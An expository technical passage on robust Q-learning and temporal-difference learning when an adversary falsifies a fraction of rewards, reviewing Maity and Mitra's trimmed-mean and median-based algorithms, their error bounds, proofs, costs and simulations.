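Clipping each reward to its known range does not stop this attack, because −1 is within the range. Clipping limits the error for this pair to 0.1 when false rewards arrive at a steady rate of 5%, but the error is 1.98 with the late burst.

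A step size of 1/n in round n would give every reward the same weight, but the learner would then pass values between states too slowly. At γ = 0.9, as much as 37% of the initial error in the Q-table could remain after 10,000 rounds. The learner can avoid this trade-off by using the whole reward history to estimate the mean reward separately, then using that estimate in an update with the larger step size, as Maity and Mitra's robust algorithm does. With a prefix budget, at most 5% of the rewards used in each estimate are false, whichever rounds the adversary attacks.

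## How can Q-learning be made robust when every state-action pair is sampled each round?

Ordinary Q-learning uses each reward once and then discards it. In the robust version that Maity and Mitra proposed in 2024, the learner keeps every reward and re-estimates each state-action pair's mean reward from the whole history in every round. Sampling is synchronous, and the adversary falsifies rewards under a prefix budget with fraction ε but cannot change the next states.

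### The algorithm

Before starting, the learner fixes the number of rounds T, a failure probability δ, a bound on ε and a bound r̄ on the size of the genuine rewards. Let N be the number of state-action pairs. In round t, the learner does the following for each pair (s,a):

1. It adds the new reward to the list of all earlier rewards for (s,a).
2. It computes the trimmed mean of the list, using the corruption fraction ε and the failure probability δ₁ = δ/(2NT).
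3. If the result is larger in size than a threshold G_t, it replaces the result with G_t or −G_t, keeping the sign. Call the outcome r̃_t(s,a).
4. It updates the table with this estimate in place of the raw reward: Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r̃_t(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ].

This algorithm withstands the late burst that drove the ordinary Q-learning entry from 1 to about −0.98 with ε = 5% and 10,000 rounds. Suppose there are four state-action pairs and δ = 5%. In round 10,000, the trimmed mean sets its cut-offs about 44% of the way in from each end of the sorted values. False rewards make up at most 10% of either half of the list, so both cut-offs equal 1 and the estimate is exactly 1. The estimate is also exactly 1 in every other round after about the 3,800th, and the entry's final value is practically 1.

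When genuine rewards never vary, as here, a simpler estimator is enough. Maity and Mitra (2026) point out that the median of a state-action pair's rewards then equals the true reward exactly, as long as fewer than half of them are false. A prefix budget with ε below 1/2 guarantees this in every round.

### Why the static guarantee applies in every round

The trimmed mean's guarantee applies to a single data set in which the clean values are independent draws from one distribution and at most a fraction ε of all values are false. The learner applies the estimator to a longer list of rewards each round, so every list must meet both conditions. Synchronous sampling meets the first by supplying one independent reward per state-action pair per round, and the prefix budget meets the second by capping the false share of the first t rewards at ε for every t.

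A whole-run budget would break the second condition, because the early estimates could then depend entirely on values that the adversary chose.

All the estimates must also be accurate at the same time, which is why δ₁ is so small. With four pairs, 10,000 rounds and δ = 5%, there are 40,000 estimates and δ₁ is 6.25 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 2.5%. This bound doesn't require independence, so it holds even though consecutive lists share all but one of their values. With this δ₁, the sampling part of the trimmed mean's error bound is only 1.9 times what it would be for a single estimate at δ = 5%.

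### What the cap is for

The threshold is

G_t = 2r̄ for t ≤ T_lim, and

G_t = r̄ + C r̄ ( √(log(4/δ₁)/t) + √ε ) for t > T_lim.

Here T_lim is 2 log(4/δ₁) rounded up, which is 32 rounds in the example with four pairs. C is the constant from the trimmed mean's guarantee. In the later rounds, G_t is the largest possible mean reward plus the largest error that the guarantee allows, so an estimate falls beyond G_t only if the guarantee has failed.

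Such failures are rare, but when one happens the estimate can be arbitrarily far off. Even a rare unbounded value invalidates the proof of convergence, which uses an inequality for sums of random errors that requires each error to be bounded with certainty. These errors come from the random next states, and their size depends on the entries of the Q-table, which contain all the past reward estimates.

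Considering only the runs in which every estimate is accurate could give the next-state errors a nonzero expected value, so that they no longer cancel. This can happen because an adversary that sees the next states can make the accuracy of later estimates depend on them.

The cap avoids this difficulty. Since C is at least 1, the capped estimate is never larger than 3Cr̄. Let B = 3Cr̄/(1−γ), and suppose that no entry of the table is larger than B in size. After an update, an entry is at most

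(1−α)B + α(3Cr̄ + γB) = B,

so a table that starts at zero never exceeds B, whatever the adversary does.

In runs where the guarantee holds throughout, the cap has no effect after round T_lim. A learner that dropped the cap then would compute the same tables in those runs, and so would satisfy the same high-probability bound. In the remaining runs, the cap keeps the error finite. Without it, an adversary could make the expected error arbitrarily large even if the guarantee failed in only one run in a million.

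To compute the threshold, the learner needs a value for C, which the paper leaves unspecified. The threshold is also loose. The explicit constants of Lugosi and Mendelson give a C of about 49, so at ε = 1% the threshold starts at about 40r̄ just after T_lim and is still 7.8r̄ in round 10,000. A constant cap at r̄ would easily fix both problems, since it is tighter and requires neither C nor ε. The true mean lies between −r̄ and r̄, so moving an estimate from outside this range to the nearer end always reduces its error, and the rest of the proof holds with smaller constants.

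The other weakness is that T_lim is too short. The trimmed mean's two cut-offs cross until the list is long enough, which takes about 900 rounds in the example at ε = 1% and 18,800 at ε = 6%. Until then the learner has to use another value, such as 0. For a fixed ε below 1/16, this doesn't change the order of the final error, because these early rounds have almost no effect by the end of a long run.

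### The guarantee

Theorem 4 of the paper assumes that ε is below 1/16 and that the step size is α = log T/((1−γ)T). With probability at least 1 − δ, the table after T rounds then satisfies

‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ ≤ d₀/T + O( r̄ log T √log(NT/δ) / ((1−γ)^{5/2} √T) + r̄√ε/(1−γ) ),

where d₀ is the largest error in the initial table.

The term d₀/T is the remaining initial error. The term with √T in the denominator is the statistical error, which matches the bound for ordinary Q-learning on clean data up to logarithmic factors. The corruption term r̄√ε/(1−γ) does not shrink with more data. It comes from multiplying the error in the mean rewards, which is of order r̄√ε, by the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). At ε = 1%, this term is a tenth of the largest possible value, r̄/(1−γ), ignoring the constant factor.

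The bound does not depend on the size of the false rewards. Maity and Mitra present this as the key point in the slides for their later algorithm. It is the main improvement over ordinary Q-learning, where a larger false reward always does more harm.

For long horizons, the statistical term takes a very long time to fall to the level of the corruption term. Ignoring constants, with four state-action pairs, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the two terms are equal after about 3.6 million rounds at γ = 0.5 and about 1.1 billion at γ = 0.9.

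### The proof

Each update moves the table towards TQ_t, the result of applying the Bellman operator to it, but with two errors:

Q_{t+1} = (1−α) Q_t + α ( TQ_t + E_t + D_t ).

The reward error E_t is the difference between the estimates r̃_t and the true mean rewards. The sampling noise D_t is γ times the difference between the value of the sampled next state and its expectation. Let d_t be the largest error in Q_t. Subtracting Q* from both sides, applying the formula repeatedly and using the contraction property gives

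d_{t+1} ≤ (1−α)^{t+1} d₀ + γ Σₖ α(1−α)^{t−k} dₖ + ‖Σₖ α(1−α)^{t−k} Dₖ‖∞ + ‖Σₖ α(1−α)^{t−k} Eₖ‖∞,

where k runs from 0 to t. The proof bounds the sums of noise and reward errors separately, because they behave differently.

The sampling noise has expected value zero given the current table, so its effects largely cancel. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality makes this precise. It concerns a sum of terms that each have expected value zero given the past, where the i-th term is certain to be at most cᵢ in size. The probability that the sum reaches λ in size is then at most

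2 exp( −λ² / (2 Σᵢ cᵢ²) ).

The cap provides the certain bound. No entry of the table exceeds 3Cr̄/(1−γ), so no entry of Dₖ exceeds Δ = 6Cγr̄/(1−γ). With the weights included, the squares of the bounds sum to at most αΔ². It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the accumulated noise is at most

Δ √(2α log(4NT/δ))

for every pair and every round.

The reward errors need a different treatment, because they do not cancel. The estimates in rounds 5,000 and 5,001 come from almost the same list, so if one is too high the other probably is too. The proof therefore adds up the absolute values of the errors. After T_lim, the trimmed mean's guarantee limits the error in round k to

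C r̄ ( √(log(4/δ₁)/k) + √ε ).

The weights α(1−α)^{t−k} sum to at most 1, so the √ε parts contribute at most Cr̄√ε in total. For the part that shrinks with k, the proof replaces each weight by α and uses the fact that 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T. With the few rounds before T_lim included, the accumulated reward error is at most

8αC r̄ √(T log(8NT/δ)) + C r̄ √ε,

again with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

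Let W be the sum of the bounds on the accumulated noise and the accumulated reward error. What remains is to solve the recursion for d_t. Suppose that the error has settled at some level d. The next error is then at most γd + W, so d can be no larger than W/(1−γ). Maity and Mitra turn this into a proof by induction, which shows that in every round

d_t ≤ (1 − α(1−γ))ᵗ d₀ + W/(1−γ).

At t = T, the chosen step size makes the factor in front of d₀ at most 1/T, and dividing W by 1−γ gives the other terms of the theorem. The exponent 5/2 comes entirely from the next-state noise. The sampling error in the reward estimates contributes only 1/(1−γ)², so for long horizons the next-state noise adds more to the bound than this error does, even though the adversary attacks only the rewards.

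### An error of order ε or √ε?

The paper's abstract describes the effect of corruption as an O(ε) term, but its theorem gives O(√ε). At ε = 1%, these terms are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The correct rate depends on what is assumed about the rewards.

The theorem assumes that genuine rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄. An error of order ε is possible for such rewards, because the learner could replace the trimmed mean with an average of rewards clipped to this range. False rewards shift that average by at most 2εr̄.

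Even the original algorithm achieves this order. Lugosi and Mendelson bound the trimmed mean's error by how much the most extreme draws contribute to the mean, plus ordinary sampling error. When no draw is more than 2r̄ from the mean, the contribution of a small fraction of draws is proportional to that fraction, and hence to ε in large samples. Theorem 4 has √ε because its proof uses a simpler form of their result that depends only on the variance.

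Maity and Mitra conjecture in the 2024 paper that the r̄√ε term is unavoidable. They reduce the problem to one state and one action, where learning Q* amounts to estimating a mean. An error of order σ√ε is unavoidable there when the variance is σ², and they substitute r̄ for σ. But the distribution behind that lower bound takes values as large as σ/√ε, which is 10r̄ when σ = r̄ and ε = 1%, well outside the permitted range. The conjecture is therefore false for rewards with a known range, but they proved in 2026 that it is correct when only the variance is bounded.

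### Rewards without a known range

The last part of the paper drops the assumption that rewards have a limited range. It requires only that every mean reward is at most B in absolute value and every variance is at most σ². If r̄ is redefined as the larger of B and σ, Theorem 4 holds with no other change, because the proof uses the range of the rewards only to bound their mean and variance.

The algorithm is therefore also useful without an adversary, when heavy-tailed rewards make plain averages unreliable.

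The redefined r̄ can make the theorem's bound looser than necessary. The trimmed mean's error depends on σ alone, so the corruption term could be σ√ε/(1−γ). If mean rewards go up to 100 but σ is 1, then at ε = 1% the numerator would fall from r̄√ε = 10 to σ√ε = 0.1.

The preprint of the 2024 paper contains no simulations, so the evidence for this algorithm is the proof. In their 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra simulated the related algorithms that learn from one state-action pair at a time, and these converged to tables near Q*.

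### What the algorithm costs

The learner keeps every reward, so its memory use grows without limit. A world with 25 states and 10 actions has 250 pairs, whose rewards take up about 2 gigabytes after a million rounds (250 million rewards at 8 bytes each). Ordinary Q-learning stores only 250 numbers for the same world. Re-sorting every list of rewards each round would also be slow, although a search tree that keeps counts and partial sums could update each estimate in about log t steps. The 2026 paper suggests using online robust estimators to reduce memory use, but leaves this to future work.

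A learner that is willing to store so much has a simpler option, which the 2024 paper does not consider. It can wait until the end of the run, compute one trimmed mean for each pair, estimate the transition probabilities from the observed next states, and find the fixed point Q̂ of the resulting Bellman operator. Let R̂ and P̂ be these estimates, and let V*(s) be the largest entry of Q* in state s. The contraction argument used earlier for false rewards gives

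‖Q̂ − Q*‖∞ ≤ ( ‖R̂ − R‖∞ + γ ‖(P̂ − P)V*‖∞ ) / (1−γ).

The next states are uncorrupted and V* is at most r̄/(1−γ) in size, so the error in P̂ contributes about r̄/((1−γ)²√T) to the bound. This is smaller than the statistical term in Theorem 4 by a factor of √(1/(1−γ)), and the corruption term has the same order. The method needs no cap, and a whole-run budget is enough because each list is used only once. The Q-learning version has the advantage of keeping a table available throughout the run.

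The algorithm also needs several numbers in advance. One is an upper bound on ε, which must be below 1/16. If the true share of false rewards exceeds the chosen bound, the guarantee no longer applies. The learner must also know r̄ to set the cap, and must fix T at the start because α and δ₁ depend on T. In the 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra describe learning without bounds on the means and variances as an open problem, which they expect to be difficult.

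The most restrictive requirement is a simulator that can sample every state-action pair in each round. In the world with 250 pairs, each round takes 250 draws, one from each pair. A robot or a trading program cannot collect samples this way because it cannot reset its environment to an arbitrary state.

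## How do the methods change when the data come from a single trajectory?

A learner without a simulator sees only one state-action pair per step, and chance determines how often each pair comes up. Even if every step were an independent draw, a pair with a long-run share of 1% would typically miss its expected 100 visits in 10,000 steps by about 10. Correlation between successive states can make the counts much more erratic. Suppose a trajectory switches between two states with probability 0.1% at each step. Each state's long-run share is a half, but over 10,000 steps its share typically deviates from that by about 15 percentage points, compared with half a point for independent draws.

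The guarantees for data from a single trajectory also assume a weaker adversary. Maity and Mitra's 2024 synchronous algorithm withstands strong contamination under a prefix budget. For a single trajectory, they prove results only for Huber contamination, in which the adversary chooses the false values but not when they appear. About a fraction ε of the rewards for each state-action pair is therefore false, even if the trajectory rarely visits that pair.

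### Evaluating a fixed policy

Maity and Mitra first solved a simpler problem, in 2025: estimating the value of each state under a fixed policy. They allow for environments with too many states to list in a table. Each state s has a vector φ(s) of K features, and the learner approximates its value by the weighted sum φ(s)·θ, so it stores only the K weights in θ. The standard algorithm, TD(0), updates the weights after every step:

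θ ← θ + α [ r + γ φ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ ] φ(s)

With clean rewards and suitable step sizes, the weights converge to a limit θ*. Applying the policy's Bellman operator to a weighted sum of features usually gives a function that is not a weighted sum of those features. If we apply the operator to the estimate with weights θ*, the weighted sum closest to the result is that same estimate.

The reward affects the update only through the product rφ(s). Let b̄ be the long-run average of this product with clean rewards. The robust version, Robust-TD, replaces rφ(s) in each update with an estimate of b̄, which it computes as follows:

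1. For each feature, it lists the products of that feature and the reward for all steps so far.
2. It keeps every τ-th product and ignores the rest, so that the remaining values are nearly independent.
3. It computes the median of means of these values, using L blocks.
4. If the resulting vector of K estimates is longer than a threshold, it replaces the vector with zero.

The learner starts updating only after a burn-in period, when it has enough data for the median of means to be reliable. The threshold handles the rare cases where the estimator fails.

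For N steps, the gap τ is log₂(6N/δ) times the mixing time. The number of blocks is about 12εn plus a logarithmic term, where n is the number of values kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in each component of b̄ is then at most of order

√ε + √(τ log(N/δ)/N),

multiplied by the larger of the rewards' standard deviation and the largest mean product. This has the same form as the trimmed mean's guarantee, except that N correlated observations count as only N/τ independent ones.

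The theorem also requires N to be at least 4Lτ. Since L is at least 12εn, this condition cannot hold for ε above 1/48, or about 2%, although the paper's model allows any ε below 1/2. With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and a mixing time of 10, the condition first holds at about 3.2 million steps, and the estimator uses only about 11,200 of them.

### What Robust-TD guarantees

Let ω be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' long-run covariance matrix, the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ along the path. If each state has its own feature, ω is simply the share of steps spent in the least-visited state. After T steps, the expected squared distance between θ and θ* is at most of order

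( τ̄σ²/T + εσ₁² ) K / ( ω²(1−γ)² ),

up to logarithmic factors in the first term. Here τ̄ is essentially the mixing time, σ₁ is the largest of 1, the bound on the mean rewards and the bound on their standard deviation, and σ also allows for the sizes of θ* and the starting weights. The corruption term is proportional to ε because the bound is for a squared error. The error itself is of order √ε, as in mean estimation.

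Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound by constructing two environments whose contaminated data look identical. For any algorithm, the error in one of them is at least of order ρ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least 1/2, where ρ bounds the rewards' standard deviation. The upper bound therefore has the right dependence on ε and γ. The lower bound doesn't show that the factor 1/ω² is necessary, and this factor can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. With 100 equally visited states, each with its own feature, K/ω² is a million. At ε = 1%, the corruption term is then about 100σ₁/(1−γ), ignoring constants. A learner that always answered zero would have an error of at most 10r̄/(1−γ), where r̄ bounds the mean rewards.

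Robust-TD saves memory by pooling the rewards of all states, but this makes a large genuine reward in a rare state look like an outlier. Suppose there is no noise and no adversary, and the reward is 100 in a state that takes up 1% of the steps and 0 everywhere else. The only feature is the constant 1, and γ = 0.9. The average reward is 1, so θ* is 10. But a learner that allows for ε = 1% uses blocks of at most about eight values, and most blocks contain no visit to the rare state. The median across blocks is therefore 0, and the learner estimates every value as 0. Keeping a separate list for each state would prevent this error but would take more memory.

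### Robust Async-Q

For Q-learning, Maity and Mitra do keep separate lists. Their 2026 algorithm, Robust Async-Q, works as follows when the path visits the pair (s,a) at step t:

1. The learner adds the reward to the list for (s,a).
2. It computes the trimmed mean of that list, adjusted for Huber contamination, with failure probability δ₁ = δ/(4T).
3. If the result is larger in size than a threshold G_t, the learner discards it and uses 0 instead.
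4. It updates the entry for (s,a) by the usual Q-learning rule, with this estimate in place of the reward. All other entries stay the same.

The 2024 algorithm moves an extreme estimate to the threshold, whereas this one sets it to 0. Both rules keep the table bounded, which the proof requires.

The correlation between states does less harm here than in Robust-TD. The behaviour policy (the rule for choosing actions during data collection) is fixed, and the reward noise is independent of everything else. So the clean rewards in each state-action pair's list are independent draws from one distribution, regardless of the path between visits. The remaining difficulty for the trimmed mean is the length of the list.

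The burn-in period deals with this. With N now denoting the number of state-action pairs, it lasts

T̄ = (104/(3λ_min)) log(8NT/δ₁)

steps, rounded up. Bernstein's inequality, a bound on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, shows that a pair with visitation probability λ has fewer than 3λt/4 visits at step t with probability at most 2 exp(−3λt/104). After T̄, every pair therefore has at least three quarters of λ_min t visits, with high probability. During the burn-in G_t is 0, so the learner treats every reward as 0 and its table, which starts at zero, does not change. Afterwards,

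G_t = Cσ̄ ( √(4 log(8/δ₁)/(3λ_min t)) + √ε ) + σ̃.

Here σ̄ bounds the standard deviation of the clean rewards, σ̃ is the larger of σ̄ and the bound on their means, and C is the constant in the trimmed mean's guarantee.

For example, with 250 pairs visited equally often, 100 million steps and δ = 5%, the burn-in lasts about 423,000 steps and guarantees each pair about 1,270 visits. At ε = 1%, the trimmed mean as the paper defines it needs nearly 10,000 values per pair, because its two cut-offs cross on shorter lists. Collecting that many takes about 2.5 million steps, and until then the learner needs a substitute value, such as 0. This hardly matters in a sufficiently long run, but no run is long enough if ε is 1/24 (about 4.2%) or more. The adjustment for Huber contamination trims at least a fraction 12ε of the values from each end, which is at least half of them when ε is that large.

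### The bound

Maity and Mitra first analyse a simplified case in which each state is an independent draw from the path's long-run distribution. With step size α = log T/(λ_min(1−γ)T), their Theorem 2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ ≤ d₀/T + O( σ̃ log T √log(NT/δ) / (λ_min^{3/2}(1−γ)^{5/2}√T) + σ̃√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)) ),

where d₀ is the largest error in the initial table. As in the synchronous case, the size of the false rewards does not matter.

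Each step moves a single entry a fraction α of the way towards its new value under the Bellman operator, while the average step moves every entry a fraction αλ(s,a) of the way. The difference between the actual and average steps has expected value zero because the states are drawn independently, so the proof bounds it together with the next-state noise.

The reward errors do not cancel. The proof treats them as if they entered the table at every step, although an entry changes only when the trajectory visits its state-action pair, and this produces the factor 1/λ_min in the corruption term. The scale in that term is σ̄ in the proof but the larger σ̃ in the theorem.

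Maity and Mitra call the guarantee near-optimal, which is accurate for its dependence on T and ε. Its dependence on rare pairs is much worse than in the best results for clean data. The number of steps needed for a given statistical error grows as 1/λ_min³, while Li, Cai and colleagues' bound for ordinary Q-learning grows as 1/λ_min. With 250 equally visited pairs, the first term is 62,500 times the second.

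### When the scale of the rewards is unknown

Computing the threshold G_t requires bounds on the means and standard deviations of the rewards. A second version, Robust Async-RAQ, replaces σ̄ and σ̃ in the threshold with tᵖ, for a whole number p that the user chooses. However large σ̃ is, tᵖ eventually exceeds it, and the new threshold is then at least as large as the old one. With σ̃ = 1,000 and p = 5, tᵖ first exceeds σ̃ at step 4, long before the burn-in ends.

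The proof is difficult because the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires a guaranteed bound on the entries of the table. The threshold previously kept every entry below a fixed size. Now the only bound that always holds is of order Tᵖ, which is 10³⁰ for a million steps and p = 5, too large for the inequality to be useful. However, the entries still stay below a fixed size except in the rare cases when a reward estimate fails.

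Maity and Mitra therefore use a refinement that Shamir and Spencer published in 1987, in a paper on random graphs. It concerns a quantity that changes n times, with each change having expected value zero given the past. Suppose that the i-th change is at most cᵢ in size with probability at least 1 − r, and at most bᵢ with certainty, where bᵢ√r ≤ cᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2n√r, the total change is at most

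√( 32 Σcᵢ² log(2/δ) ) + √r Σbᵢ.

The large bounds bᵢ now enter only after multiplication by √r. The learner can make r as small as necessary by demanding more certainty from the trimmed mean, so it sets

δ₁ = δ²/(512 N² T^{2p+3}).

In the example with 250 pairs and 100 million steps, δ₁ is about 10⁻¹¹⁴ for p = 5. The error depends on the square root of log(1/δ₁), which is only about 3.4 times as large as before. Usable cut-offs do take longer to reach. At ε = 1%, each pair now needs about 106,000 visits, or about 26 million steps in total.

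The final bound has the same form as Theorem 2, except that σ̃^{1+1/(2p)} replaces σ̃ in the statistical term and σ̄ in the corruption term. For σ̃ = 1,000, the extra factor σ̃^{1/(2p)} is about 32 when p = 1 and about 2 when p = 5. A larger p reduces this factor but also increases the bound in proportion to √p. The best p depends on the unknown σ̃, but Maity and Mitra suggest that values from 5 to 10 are enough in practice.

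The threshold grows too fast to offer much practical protection, since at p = 5 it exceeds 10³⁰ after a million steps. The trimmed mean provides most of the protection, while the threshold is needed for the proof.

### Using only every τ-th observation

In a single trajectory, the current state depends on earlier states, which have already influenced the table, so the difference between an actual and an average update no longer has expected value zero. Maity and Mitra solve this by having the learner use only every τ-th observation, where τ is the mixing time multiplied by log₂(2T/δ), rounded up.

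A coupling argument justifies the subsampling. After one mixing time, the distribution of the state is within total-variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, and after ℓ mixing times it is within 2^(−ℓ). One can then construct a sequence of independent draws alongside the subsampled path so that the two differ anywhere with probability at most T × 2^(−ℓ), which the chosen τ makes at most δ/2. When the two sequences agree, the algorithm produces the same table from either, so the guarantee for independent draws also applies to the subsampled path.

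The corruption term does not change, and the statistical term grows by a factor of √τ. With a mixing time of 10 in the same example, τ is 320, so the learner uses only 312,500 of its 100 million observations, or 1,250 per pair. The trimmed mean would need several times as many observations even if the reward scale were known. In Li, Cai and colleagues' bound for clean data, the mixing time appears only in a separate term, so it does not multiply the statistical term.

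Maity and Mitra's later batching algorithm splits the trajectory into batches and robustly estimates the whole Bellman operator from each one, which also protects the learner against false state observations.

### Rewards without noise

The median that Maity and Mitra propose for noise-free rewards also works with a single trajectory. It equals R(s,a) as long as more than half of the rewards listed for the pair (s,a) are genuine.

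Under coin-toss corruption, false rewards can form a majority by chance, but this is unlikely in long lists. At ε = 10%, the probability is about 0.9% after 5 visits and less than two in ten million after 25. Once true rewards are the majority in every list, the learner updates its table with the true mean rewards, as ordinary Q-learning does with clean data, and the √ε term disappears. This works for any ε below 1/2, although it takes more visits as ε approaches 1/2.

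The result is consistent with the lower bound for Q-learning, which is proportional to the rewards' standard deviation and is therefore zero here. The result depends on a separate list for each pair. In the earlier example with a reward of 100 in a rare state, Robust-TD fails even without noise because the pooled rewards still vary between states.

### Simulations

Maity and Mitra tested the 2026 algorithms in three artificial environments and three standard games, with 100 runs for each setting. The games include FrozenLake, where the learner must cross a frozen grid without falling into holes, and Taxi, where it must pick up a passenger and drop them off at a destination.

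| Environment | Clean rewards | False rewards | ε | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.7 | Means 0 to 10, variance 5 | Shifted by −10⁴ | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | Known scale; also unknown scale with p = 1, 2, 5 at ε = 0.1% |
| 50 states, 20 actions, γ = 0.9 | Means 0 to 20, variance 0.5 | Shifted by −10⁵ | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | Known scale |
| 100 states, 50 actions, γ = 0.9 | Means 0 to 5, variance 1 | Shifted by −10ᵗ at step t | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | Unknown scale, p = 3 |
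| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 grid | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0, plus noise | Goal reward becomes −10 to −10⁹ | 10%, 20%, 30% | Known scale, 90,000 episodes |
| CliffWalking | −1 per step, −100 at the cliff | Cliff penalty becomes 10 to 10⁵ | 10%, 20%, 30% | Unknown scale, p = 3, 80,000 episodes |
| Taxi | −1 per step, 20 for a correct drop-off, −10 for an illegal action | Drop-off reward becomes −10 to −10⁶ | 10%, 20%, 30% | Known scale, 80,000 episodes |

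Maity and Mitra plot their results as curves and report that the robust versions of Q-learning, unlike the ordinary one, consistently converged to a neighbourhood of Q*. In the 25-state world, this held for both single-trajectory data and independent states. The robust algorithm also remained stable when rewards were uncorrupted but heavy-tailed, in tests with variances from 1 to 10. To evaluate the policies learned in Taxi, Maity and Mitra froze the Q-table after every 100 training episodes and used it to play 200 uncorrupted episodes.

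The algorithms did much better in these tests than the theorem guarantees. In the 25-state world at ε = 0.1%, the corruption term σ̃√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)) is at least 264 before any constant factor is applied, because λ_min cannot exceed 1/250. With σ̄ in place of σ̃, the term is at least 59. No true value exceeds 33.3, so estimating every value as zero would satisfy either bound.

The theory also doesn't cover the tests in the games, because at ε = 10% the paper's formula for the trimmed mean gives no valid cut-offs. These simulations must have used different ones. The attacks are mostly crude. A shift of −10,000 is easy to trim when genuine rewards lie within a few units of their mean. The lower bounds rely on false values about σ/√ε from the mean, or about 22 for a variance of 5 and ε = 1%. No test in the three artificial environments uses shifts of that size.

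### What the learner must know in advance

The algorithms need the following quantities, besides the length of the run and the failure probability:

| Algorithm | Bound on ε | Measure of rarity | Reward scale | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TD | Yes | ω | Yes | Yes |
| Robust Async-Q, independent states | Yes | λ_min | Yes | No |
| Robust Async-RAQ, independent states | Yes | λ_min | No | No |
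| Robust Async-RAQ, single path | Yes | λ_min | No | Yes |

They also need the constant C for the threshold. Maity and Mitra used a value of about 100 in their experiments.

Several of these requirements arise even when the data are clean. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, note that analyses of TD learning with clean data often require knowing ω or the mixing time, both of which are hard to estimate in practice. Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, remove the need for ω on clean data, but their step size still depends on the mixing time.

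The learner can estimate λ_min from how often it has visited each pair. According to Maity and Mitra, however, there seems to be no finite-time guarantee for Q-learning with such an estimate in its step size, even without corruption. Underestimating λ_min is safer than overestimating it. An underestimate lengthens the burn-in and makes the steps larger and noisier, but the initial error still fades. If the learner assumes a value ten times too high, its steps are ten times too small. The proof then guarantees only that the initial error shrinks by a factor of T^{0.1} instead of T, so about 16% of it could remain after 100 million steps.

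The learner can also estimate the mixing time from a single path. Both estimates are possible because the adversary does not change the states. The learner cannot estimate ε from the rewards in a similar way, because moderate false rewards can look like genuine draws from a slightly different distribution. It therefore needs an upper bound on ε from outside the data.

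## How much error is unavoidable, and does control of timing add to it?

Even a learner that knows ε exactly and has unlimited data cannot always recover Q*. In their 2026 paper on asynchronous Q-learning, Maity and Mitra prove a lower bound for rewards with variance at most σ². For every estimator, there is an environment in which Huber contamination causes an error of at least

σ√ε/(8(1−γ))

with probability at least 1/4. The number of samples does not appear in the bound, which holds even if the learner observes every state-action pair in every round.

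### From a mean to Q*

The proof uses environments with one state and one action. The learner collects rewards with mean R forever, so Q* = R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ). Estimating Q* is therefore equivalent to estimating R, with every error multiplied by 1/(1−γ).

The rest is a version of the earlier two-distribution argument. In environment 1, the genuine reward is σ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)) and 0 otherwise. Environment 2 has −σ/√ε in place of σ/√ε. When the coin toss lets the adversary act in environment 1, it reports −σ/√ε half the time, σ/√ε a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. In environment 2 it reverses the signs. For σ = 1, ε = 1% and γ = 0.9, this gives:

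| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine rewards | 10 with probability 0.25%, otherwise 0 | −10 with probability 0.25%, otherwise 0 |
| Mean reward | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Q* | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rewards received | 10 and −10 with probability 0.5% each, otherwise 0 | The same |

Any estimate of Q* is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two environments, and the learner's data have the same distribution in both, so every estimator must make an error this large at least half the time in one of them. The theorem gives a weaker bound, an error of at least 0.125 at least a quarter of the time, because its proof uses a general-purpose inequality and a smaller threshold than the example allows. At γ = 0.99, the same rewards make an error of 2.5 unavoidable.

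### The gap for rarely visited pairs

The corruption term for Robust Async-Q, the single-trajectory algorithm from the same paper, depends on ε and γ in the same way but has an extra factor of 1/λ_min. With 250 equally visited state-action pairs, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of at least 250.

Maity and Mitra's intuition for the extra factor is that poisoning the data for the least-visited pair makes its mean reward harder to estimate. But when coin tosses decide which rewards are corrupted, the corruption can't be targeted at that pair, so once enough rewards have been recorded for it, their trimmed mean is off by only the order of σ√ε.

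The factor comes from counting reward errors at every step instead of only at visits. Counting only the errors at visits removes it, although the paper does not do this. For a pair with visitation probability λ, a reward error at step k has weight α(1−αλ)^{t−k} in the table at step t. These weights sum to as much as 1/λ over all steps, but only to about 1 over the visits. With 250 pairs, 100 million independent draws and γ = 0.9, chance changes the total over visits by only about 1.5%. The corruption term for Robust Async-Q should therefore also be of order σ√ε/(1−γ).

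### One update per epoch

Maity and Mitra close the gap differently in their batching paper of July 2026. Their algorithm, BR-Async-Q, divides the T steps into K epochs of H steps each and keeps the Q-table fixed within an epoch. It allows the adversary to falsify rewards with probability ε_R and reports of the next state with probability ε_Y. In each epoch, the learner does the following:

1. At every visit to a pair (s,a), it stores the reward and the largest current table entry in the reported next state.
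2. At the end of the epoch, it computes the trimmed mean of the pair's rewards and limits the result to a threshold, as the synchronous algorithm does.
3. It averages the stored next-state values for the pair.
4. It adds γ times this average to the reward estimate, which gives an estimate of (TQ)(s,a). If the path did not visit the pair during the epoch, it uses 0.
5. It moves every entry of the table a fraction α of the way to its new estimate, then discards the stored data.

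The number of epochs is K = 2 log T/(1−γ), rounded up, and the step size is α = log T/((1−γ)K). This makes α almost 1/2, so each update moves the table about halfway to its new estimate. Such large steps are possible because each update uses many observations of every state-action pair. Ordinary Q-learning needs tiny steps because it updates from a single noisy observation.

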